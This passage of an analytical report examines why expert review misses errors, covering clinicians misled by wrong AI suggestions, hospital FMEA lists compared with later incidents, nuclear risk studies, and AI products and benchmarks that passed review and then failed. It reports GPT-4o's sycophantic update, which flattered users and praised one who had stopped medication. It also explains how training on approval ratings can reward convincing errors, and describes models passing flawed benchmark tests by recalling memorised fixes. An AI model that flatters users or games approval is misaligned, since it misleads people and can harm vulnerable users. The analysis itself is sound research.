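Compared with working without AI, the nurses did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were at their best and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Nurses did well if they were more worried about patients who were heading for an emergency than about those who were not. With misleading predictions, they were often more worried about the patients who were not. Morey and colleagues believe that the prediction changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and that the nurses could not reliably tell when it was wrong. They don't think the nurses lacked effort, and the nurses did not lack the knowledge, since they had handled some of the same cases easily without AI. Highlighting the relevant data alongside the prediction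 did not significantly change the result.

Morey and colleagues developed the method and are promoting its use, and nearly all the participants were students. But another simulation had a similar result. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals made more accurate diagnoses when AI support was correct, but when it was incorrect, they were significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

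The evidence on who resists wrong advice is mixed. Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists resist it, but Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from an LLM improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions took away much of the improvement. The people who gain most from the AI may therefore also be the most at risk when they trust it.

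Less is known about the effect of limited time. Goulas and colleagues suggest that time pressure and fatigue might make people rely on the AI more, or trust their own judgment instead. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, so the effort of checking does seem to matter. A physician who has to open three screens to confirm a kidney value may accept the summary partly because she trusts it and partly because checking takes effort. An experiment would have to vary trust and effort separately to show which matters more.

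### How experts check, and which errors convince them

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, scientists checked AI answers about papers they had written themselves, so they had about as much relevant knowledge as a reviewer can have. One scientist, who had worked on a large microphone array, read an answer about how the team had tested it before use. The scientist judged the answer accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. They also marked a mistake about the order of the tests. A model developer who read the same answer noted that crucial information was missing but did not catch the mistake about the order.

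Without prompting, the scientists found errors of correctness and completeness, but they tended to overlook subtle fabrications and faulty citations until they saw the list of error patterns. This makes sense, because an author notices at once when an answer misstates her results, but she has to look up a plausible citation to find out that it is wrong. The scientists also prioritized different kinds of error, so two equally qualified reviewers may not be doing the same check.

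Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment, particularly when they saw its explanation first. The raters in Dong and colleagues' experiment had already committed to a judgment, which may be why the wrong scores pulled so few of their ratings towards them. Judging first is hard to justify in a hospital, however, because a physician who has to write her own summary of each patient's stay no longer saves any time by using the AI.

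Asking the AI to explain itself takes less effort, but studies conflict on whether it helps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians shown systematically biased AI predictions were accurate 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping* adds that explanations can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians judging written radiology cases were better at correcting an LLM's mistakes when it explained the reasoning behind its diagnosis. Whether an explanation helps an expert probably depends on whether it reveals the flaw or makes the wrong answer sound better.

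A confident label can also keep experts from learning from results. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI system wrongly sorted patients with an invented disease into those who would respond strongly to a treatment and those who would not. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, yet doctors judged it highly effective in the first and moderately effective in the second. They made the same mistake when the treatment did nothing.

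#### Why approval can select for convincing errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that the fluent, assured language of generative models makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found tested this directly. A related concern is that reviewers remove the errors they recognize, so those that remain are mostly convincing.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, half obviously wrong and half plausible, and experts catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the plausible ones. Their review helps a lot, removing 55 errors (45 obvious and 10 plausible), but 40 of the 45 that remain are plausible. If the same experts review the remaining answers, they will catch only 28% of them, down from 55% in the first review, even though they are just as skilled as before.

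When AI developers train models on experts' scores, the training rewards a wrong answer that the expert believed as much as a correct one. It discourages obvious mistakes but may encourage the kinds that experts overlook. The strength of this effect depends on the model and on how well the scorers check, so an overall rise in experts' approval does not by itself show that a model has become more accurate. Someone also has to compare approved answers with a source of truth that the scorers did not have.

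A warning from another source can make up for some of this. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light that showed how three other LLMs rated its recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can only help with errors that the other models detect, so an error they miss might come with a green light that reassures the physician. Even so, specific warnings seem more promising than general ones. Megalokonomou, one of the economists behind the teacher experiment, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*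 that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong."

### How far planted errors resemble real ones

Someone has to think of an error before planting it, so planted errors can't include ones that nobody imagined. Researchers also need to be sure that it is an error and that reviewers had a fair chance of finding it. Dong and colleagues left out errors that a rater could recognize only with knowledge from outside the video. That is sensible in an experiment on attention and trust, but it excludes cases like the invented reasons for a dose change at the hospital, which a reader could detect only by opening the patient's record.

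Planted errors are also far more common in these experiments than real errors should be in practice. In the two physician trials, some participants saw errors in half of their cases, and 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's experiment had one. If rarity affects readers of text as it affects radiologists, people would catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in these experiments. A radiologist who sees a long run of bad suggestions may also start to distrust all of them, and that distrust would fade with a system that is nearly always right.

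Experts have some advantages in real work that they lack in these experiments. For example, a nurse can look at the patient, and a physician can phone a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of LLM support have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. Goulas and colleagues tried to make the errors in their experiment realistic by having GPT-4o grade the same exercises and checking that it made similar mistakes.

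*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. The trial tested whether specialists who received an AI system's assessment before seeing a patient copied it. Copying should have made their notes differ from those of specialists without the assessment, but a classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about rare errors, because a physician who accepts one wrong detail in a thousand notes would hardly change the overall pattern.

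Expert review also helped in the video experiment. For the AI scores that Dong and colleagues had not altered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's comments, and they agreed more with one another. No comparison group scored the videos twice without the AI's comments, so practice may explain part of the gain. In addition, the correct scores came from a single researcher who had already read the AI's comments. A smaller improvement remained when the reference scores used only the raters' first judgments.

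A hospital could measure its own reviewers' detection rate using the method that Evans and colleagues used in breast screening. Over several months, it would slip summaries with known errors into the physicians' ordinary work, few enough to keep errors rare, and withdraw them before they reached a family doctor. With 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 44% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The hospital would need separate detection rates for wrong doses, omissions and invented reasons. It would still have no rate for summaries based on recorded conversations until someone thought of planting an error in one.

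## Expert hazard analyses compared with the incidents that followed

Incident reports, unlike planted errors, can describe failures that nobody had imagined. Hospitals and nuclear regulators have long asked experts to list in advance how a process or a plant could fail, and researchers can compare some of those lists with recorded incidents.

### How a team fills in the worksheet

Hospitals usually analyse hazards with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which they adopted from the aerospace and car industries. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes five steps. The hospital picks a high-risk process and assembles a team from the professions involved. The team draws the process as a flowchart and lists how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually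 from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN). A high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. Finally, the team recommends changes.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. The row below comes from that analysis. A separate calculation checks each patient's radiation dose before treatment, and the team worried that someone might override a failed check.

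| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Cause | Occurrence | Prevention | Means of detection | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose check | Someone overrides a failed check | Error in the dose | 9 | Human error | 4 | Clear flowcharts, training | None | 10 | 360 |

Multiplying the three scores has no sound mathematical basis. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. At the cancer centre, calling the wrong patient for treatment scored 10 for severity but only 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. Its RPN of 40 ranked it 31st out of 36 failure modes. The top-ranked failure, with an RPN of 400, was coaching a patient's breathing when the patient didn't need it, which had a severity of 5. A team that addressed only the top ten would have foreseen treating the wrong patient but done nothing more about it. Gilmore and Rowbottom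 therefore prefer to rank failures by severity first and keep the three scores separate.

An FMEA also takes time. The one at the cancer centre took about 30 staff hours, and Gilmore and Rowbottom cite another radiotherapy team that spent 258 hours on 409 failure modes. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in a children's hospital service, where staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the others for lack of time.

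### Matching incidents to the list

To check a finished list of failure modes, someone collects incident reports about the same process and looks for a listed failure mode that fits each report. The share of reports with a match is the share of reported incidents the team had anticipated.

Shebl and colleagues compared expert hazard analyses with reported incidents for vancomycin and gentamicin, two intravenous antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. Two teams of seven, from hospitals in the same London trust, each listed 50 possible failures. The trust's database contained 52 incidents with these drugs between January 2006 and January 2009, of which 22 were within the scope of the analysis. The two lists together covered 13 of those 22. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions that specified the wrong way of giving the drug.

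An omitted dose is one of the most common errors on a ward. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, lists each team's five top-ranked failures. One team wrote in the effects column that unclear changes to a drug chart could result in "no dose given at all". But neither team listed an omitted dose as a failure in its own right, so neither scored it or looked for its other causes.

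The result also depends on who does the matching. One team had listed giving a drug by the wrong route, and Shebl did not count this as a match for prescribing the wrong route. A more generous reader might have, and the lists would then have covered 15 of the 22 incidents. (The thesis counts 23 incidents and 14 matches, which hardly changes the share.)

At the cancer centre, Gilmore and Rowbottom found 38 incident reports from a two-year period in which 750 patients had the treatment. Thirteen of the incidents matched nothing on the team's list. Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were weekly images that nobody took. In another case, nobody told a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable.

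The team had talked mostly about people doing the wrong thing and much less about people doing nothing or acting late. Gilmore and Rowbottom suspect that the scoring was partly responsible, because a delay seldom causes physical harm that a team can quantify. If delays count as omissions, omissions account for nine of the 13 unmatched reports here and seven of the nine in London. A flowchart may encourage this gap because it shows a series of actions, and people naturally ask how someone could do an action badly. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest also asking what ensures that each step happens.

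An incident can count as anticipated even when the analysis underestimated its risk. The cancer centre's list included an oncologist outlining the tumour wrongly, but the team scored this for a gross error, which a colleague would have a fair chance of noticing. When Gilmore and Rowbottom rescored it for a subtle error, which would also have counted as anticipated, the RPN doubled from 120 to 240.

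Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, compared 63 failure modes that a team had predicted for the planning of high-precision radiotherapy with 33 near misses from their department's records. Twenty failures appeared in both lists, so the team had missed 13 of the 33 that staff had reported, or 39%. The paper reports that the analysis missed 17% of actual failures, but it divides the 13 by all 76 different failures in the two lists, and 43 of those were predictions that no report had confirmed. The 39% is close to the 41% in London and the 34% at the cancer centre. This is partly luck, because the studies had so few incidents and used such different rules for matching.

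The failures that Yang's team missed were significantly less severe than those it predicted. The same was true at the cancer centre, where none of the four failure modes that Gilmore and Rowbottom added after reading the reports had a risk priority number above 64. In these two departments, the experts had apparently thought of most of the dangerous failures and overlooked the minor ones.

### A test on later incidents

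To some extent, these three studies tested whether experts could recall what had already gone wrong in their own hospital, rather than foresee new failures. Yang and colleagues used incident reports from before the hazard analysis. The London teams met in mid-2007 according to the thesis (the paper gives 2009), so some of their incidents had already happened. Gilmore and Rowbottom give no date for their team's meeting. The overlap with past incidents makes the experts' omissions more surprising, but weaker evidence about failures that have yet to happen.

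*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 failure modes from an earlier failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with the incidents that staff at a German hospital later reported. The reporting screen had a button for each listed failure and another for anything new. Over 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis. The list covered 91 of these and had no match for the other 42 (32%).

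This share overstates how well the list anticipated failures. Of the 91 matched reports, 68 concerned one failure mode, in which someone left out, mislabelled or wrongly outlined a healthy organ that the radiation had to avoid. Excluding those reports, the list covered 23 and missed 42. Twelve of the 23 listed failure modes matched no reports.

From the 42 unmatched reports, Kornek and colleagues derived 16 new failure modes, with RPNs about as high as those of the original 23. In one, an experimental deep-learning model that outlines tumours on scans could mark harmless tissue, such as a bleed, as a metastasis. The hospital gave this a severity of 8. The result conflicts with the reassuring pattern in the other two departments. One reason may be that Kornek and colleagues scored every failure by its worst possible outcome. Another may be that a safety officer proposed the scores for the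 new failures after reading about an incident, and a failure that has just happened can seem more serious than one that has only been predicted. It therefore remains unclear whether experts mainly miss the less dangerous failures.

### Two teams, one process

The London study also tested whether two teams would produce the same analysis. The teams worked in parallel under the same rules, with the same drug guidelines, and drew similar flowcharts. But only 17 failures appeared on both lists, so each team found about a third of the failures the other found.

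The capture-recapture formula gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. With 50 failures on each list and 17 in common, the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. The two lists together contained 83, which leaves about 64 on neither. The true number could be lower, because the teams sometimes described the same problem at different levels of detail, and a strict reader would count it twice. It could be higher if some failures are easier to think of than others, which is probably the case for doctors, nurses and pharmacists from the same trust.

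The teams disagreed even more about priorities. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. One team thought nurses gave a dose at the wrong time once or twice a year at most, and the other thought it happened every three or four days. If the trust had acted on every failure with an RPN of at least 168, it would have had to address three from one team's list and 34 from the other's.

Some of the differences reflect who was on each team. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews in its flowchart. Shebl could not match the members' experience exactly, and two teams are too few to show how much lists vary in general. Still, the differences cast doubt on the claim in *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* that the method has a high capability to identify "all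 potential failure modes".

The instructions probably limited the lists as well. In the ground rules, Shebl asked the teams for failures they met in their daily practice. More recently, a radiotherapy team in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* went through its process step by step and discussed "known failures". An FMEA that starts this way collects useful experience, but it gives the team no reason to think about failures that have never happened.

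### What incident records leave out

Staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system picked up about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports picked up 1% of prescribing errors.

The London trust's own audits show that the log can greatly undercount failures. Both teams estimated that a doctor prescribed a wrong dose about once a week, or roughly 150 times in three years. Shebl could match only two reports from those three years to this failure. But in a four-week audit in 2006, nine of 19 patients on gentamicin had the wrong first dose. That is more than two a week for one of the two drugs, so the teams' estimate was much closer to the truth than the log's count.

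The log therefore cannot show that a prediction was a false alarm. The 43 unconfirmed predictions in Yang's department may include failures that happen every month without anyone reporting them. But an incident in the log did happen, so if the team's list has no place for it, the team missed something. The percentage missed is uncertain because some kinds of incident are easier to report than others. Physicists and radiographers, not doctors, filed all 38 reports at the cancer centre. Delays and missed appointments may be over-represented because these staff notice them and have little reason to hide them.

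Preventing incidents can also make an FMEA look less accurate than it was. Suppose that 100 incidents would occur without intervention, and a team foresees 80 of them. If the hospital uses the team's list to prevent 60 of those, the log will contain 40 incidents, of which the team foresaw 20. Its apparent success rate will be 50% instead of 80%. Something like this may have happened at Kornek's hospital, where the reports came after the list, but it cannot explain what the team overlooked in Yang's department, where the near misses came before the list.

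### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Nuclear engineers had too few serious accidents to check a list of hazards against, so they tried to calculate the risk. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by a group under the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used fault trees to estimate how likely a serious accident was at American power reactors. The analysts traced how a reactor could lose its cooling, then combined failure rates for pumps, valves and people along each path. Such an estimate includes only the paths that analysts have identified.

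It also depends on how the failures along a path are related. Suppose a reactor has two cooling systems, and each fails to start once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that one event in 10,000, such as a flood, disables both. The chance of losing both becomes

(1/1,000)² + 1/10,000 ≈ 101 in a million

This is about 100 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Making each system ten times more reliable would hardly change the result. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with backup software.

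A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed how a common cause can arise. In March 1975, a few months before the final version of the study came out, a worker using a candle to find air leaks around some cables set fire to the sealing foam. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables. Because cables for several safety systems ran close together, one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and its operators kept the core covered with pumps meant for other purposes. An analyst needed to know where the cables ran and how people tested the seals to see the danger, because a diagram of the pumps and valves would have shown separate systems.

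The NRC later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) that they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that the error bands around them were too narrow. Slovic and colleagues quote their reasons, which include too little data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty from one stage of the calculation to the next. These faults would have made the bands too narrow even if the fault trees had been complete, and any missing path would add to the problem.

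The group also criticised how the study's staff had handled outside experts. According to an NRC summary, the study was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning, and the staff had ignored or evaded some cogent objections. Some warnings had therefore reached the people who could act on them.

People on both sides of the nuclear debate have cited the Lewis review. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he had no reason to think that Rasmussen's group had understated the risk itself. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the review with one by the electricity industry's research institute, and concluded that the Rasmussen study's risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the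 NRC responded to the Lewis review by announcing that it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk reliable.

Analysts sometimes leave a possible failure out on purpose. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that reactor risk studies assume that ageing does no damage, that the vessel around the core cannot fail, and that workers make fewer mistakes than plants record. Widening the error band around the remaining failures does not correct for an omission, because the calculation gives the excluded failure a probability of zero.

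### Three Mile Island, Fukushima and hindsight

In March 1979, about six months after the Lewis review, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. This was mostly a failure to act on known hazards. The Reactor Safety Study had named small losses of coolant and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk. A valve had also stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, where the operators made the same mistake but found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that it could happen again, but his warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania.

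The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan was a common-cause failure on a larger scale. A tsunami flooded the plant and disabled nearly all its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The accident brought new scrutiny to the completeness of risk analyses, partly because most had treated one reactor at a time and so left out disasters that strike several together. Yet the plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, far higher than the plant was designed to withstand. It asked for further study and did not build new defences in time.

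The 2008 calculation now looks like a plain warning, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The owner's engineers had many calculations about other dangers, most of which have never materialised. To judge how clear the warning was, an investigator would have to look at all the warnings from that time, including those that were not followed by an incident.

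The same caution applies to the omitted doses in London, which look like an obvious gap to anyone who has seen the incident log. Shebl and colleagues sent the teams' lists to 56 other health professionals, and three consultants replied. One said the lists left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight. The paper does not mention any of the three noticing that omitted doses were missing from the lists. With so few replies, this is only weak evidence that the gap was harder to see beforehand than it is now.

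Hindsight affects how harshly people judge a team for an omission, but it does not change what the team listed. A qualified team following the standard procedure can therefore leave out common failures in its own field. Hindsight also does not affect the finding that a second team may produce a very different list, because that finding does not depend on incident reports. The evidence does not establish what share of all failures a team misses. It is even weaker evidence about failures without precedent, since nearly everything the hospital teams missed was routine.

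If the hospital with the AI discharge summaries had carried out an FMEA, a second team and a year of incident reports would probably have lengthened its list of possible failures. They might have added the missing cardiology appointments, because a missed follow-up is a familiar kind of incident. Incident reports could not have helped the hospital anticipate the problem with the recorded conversations, because it did not yet have the recording software.

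## Cases where AI systems and tests passed expert review and then failed

AI companies and research groups have published several accounts of failures that their own reviews missed, some detailed enough to show where the review went wrong. In most of these cases, someone had already thought of the failure, but the concern was lost later in the review.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing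 radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update had passed several checks. Results from automated tests of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the model at length. They were experts in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

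OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec instructed models not to be sycophantic. But nobody had listed sycophancy among the things testers should look for, and none of the tests required before release measured it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some still reported that the model felt slightly off.

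OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the test results and user data were favourable. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The case is therefore partly one in which decision-makers overruled a warning. A tester told to look for sycophancy might have identified the problem by name, which would have made it harder to dismiss than a feeling. To stop the release, the decision-makers would still have had to give that finding more weight than the user data.

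The user data was also weaker evidence than it looked. Among other things, the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI also measured thumbs-up ratings when it tried the new version on users, so the model did well on a test that partly measured what it had been trained to get.

OpenAI's early assessment was that many adjustments had caused the problem in combination. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

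It is hard to say how bad the decision was given what the team knew at the time. "Slightly off" is a vague warning, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. The more often they had, the more reason the team had to discount the warning. The account also comes from the company that made the mistake. Georgetown Law asks who authorised the release and what internal documents show about the company's knowledge of the risk, and notes that OpenAI had not arranged any independent check of its fixes.

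OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an impression and the user data looks good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop launches, so a poor sycophancy score might not have stopped this launch.

People do not seem to have foreseen one part of the failure. OpenAI writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The change made the failure more serious, because it is dangerous to flatter someone who has just stopped taking medication, whereas flattery about an essay is a nuisance.

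### A misnamed part of the brain

Google researchers described Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models, in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024). A sample report that the model generated on a head scan listed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The brain has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which carries blood to the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia.

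According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors and was reviewed by medical professionals before publication, but none of them caught the mistake. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed it when he read the paper after its release. Google first corrected the term in a blog post without disclosing the change. After Moore complained publicly, Google restored the model's original wording and added a caption saying that "basilar" was a common mis-transcription the model had learned from its training data. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article.

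Readers missed this failure even though it was in plain view. Any neurologist knows the right name, so they probably saw the word they expected. The number of authors makes the miss sound worse than it was, though. The paper also covers chest X-rays, skin, eyes, tissue samples and genetics, so most authors probably had no reason to read one head scan report closely. In a review with 50 names on it, only two or three people may have done so.

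Doctors disagree with Google about how much the error matters. Google says that the error did not change the report's meaning and that the model had correctly spotted something a radiologist missed. Maulin Shah, the chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, called the confusion "super dangerous", because doctors usually treat a problem in the artery very differently from one in the basal ganglia. Google is probably right that a neurologist would guess what the model meant in this report. But a reader who silently corrects wrong words will also do it when their guess is wrong. And if the model did learn the term from its training data, people had written it in earlier reports and others had not corrected it.

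The case is also mild, because the report was an illustration in a research paper and no patient's care depended on it. Google's researchers did not claim the system was ready for hospitals. Experts had judged only 53% of its reports on three-dimensional scans clinically acceptable.

The Verge also describes a failure that depended on how the question was worded. Judy Gichoya, a radiology professor at Emory University, showed MedGemma, a newer Google model, an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. The model found the problem when her question included the patient's age and sex, but answered that the chest was normal when she simply asked what it saw in the X-ray. A reviewer who had tried only the first wording would have had good reason to approve the answer, and reading it more closely would not have revealed the failure.

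### Coding problems that developers had screened

Experts also check the tests used to judge AI systems. SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming tasks from open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a repair that passes a set of tests it cannot see. By 2024, OpenAI had found that some of these tests rejected good repairs, so it organised a screening, which it described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

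The screening was careful. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems, and each developer first had to pass a trial on problems that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. The developers judged whether each description left out something a solver needed and whether the hidden tests would reject valid fixes. Three developers rated each problem separately, and OpenAI dropped the problem if even one found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the problems. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark consists of 500 of the remaining problems.

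OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw the engineers reported.

| Result of the audit | Problems | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
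|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the repair | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check for something the description does not ask for | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other serious flaws | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| No serious flaw found | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |
| Not audited | 362 | – | 72.4% |

The audit found serious flaws in 82 problems, or 59.4% of those it covered. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one reason for such trouble, so this percentage can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum for the share with serious flaws. The other 362 problems are unlikely to have tests that reject good repairs, since o3 kept passing them, but some may have tests that are too lenient. An audit that starts from failures would not find those, because a lenient test would let a bad repair through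 every time.

One of the flawed problems comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The problem's hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentions. A model could write a correct fix, call the function something else, and fail the tests. A developer who compares these tests with the project's original fix will find that they match. To see the flaw, she has to imagine another programmer solving the problem differently.

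The screeners knew about this kind of flaw and read all 500 problems, but they did not notice it. The engineers in 2026 had twice as many people on each problem, and they had reason to suspect that something might be wrong because a capable model had failed repeatedly. They may also have been stricter. The first team could rate a flaw as minor and keep the problem, and no outside authority has settled which team used the right standard.

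#### What the models had already seen

OpenAI found a second fault in the benchmark, which the screening could not have prevented. The projects behind SWE-bench are public, and AI developers train their models on public code, so a model's training data may include both a problem and its repair. OpenAI checked for this by using GPT-5 to prompt three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model could do so when given only a task's identification number.

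None of those three models existed when the developers screened the problems, so nobody could have measured what the models would remember. But the 2024 announcement had already warned of the general problem, that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. The developers had to judge whether each problem was fair, and the newer models did not change whether those judgments were right, so this should not be counted as the developers' mistake.

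Each fault also makes the other harder to detect. If a test requires a function name that the description leaves out, a model that has never seen the problem will usually fail, while one that has memorized the original fix can pass. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled from the project's release notes an option that the hidden tests required but the description did not explicitly request.

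The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve without remembering the answer, a model that didn't remember any of the answers could score at most 83.6%. Some of the problems may only have been very hard, so the true ceiling may be higher. Even so, the last few points of progress towards it could come from better programming or from remembering more answers, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

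### An endorsement and a set of mathematics problems

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, mostly because of overly strict tests, tests that let incomplete fixes pass, vague descriptions or misleading instructions.

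An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 of the tasks broken. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers reported more than twice as often. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

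An automatic process drew SWE-bench Pro's tasks from the histories of software projects, and OpenAI describes no original screening by experts. So the expert error here was made by OpenAI's own experts, when they recommended the benchmark. In February they reported that they had checked it for tasks that models remembered and had found far fewer than in its predecessor. They reported no check of whether its tests were fair, although they had just found dozens of unfair tests in the predecessor. The evidence behind their recommendation therefore did not include a sample that could reveal unfair tests.

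According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because of another flaw, which let some models copy solutions from the projects' histories instead of working them out.

FrontierMath is a closer parallel to the screening of 2024. It consists of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in the first three of the four difficulty tiers, and used 10% as a cautious figure.

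The following May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 42% may include lesser errors that the 7% did not count, but even the share flagged for fatal errors was about three times the cautious figure.

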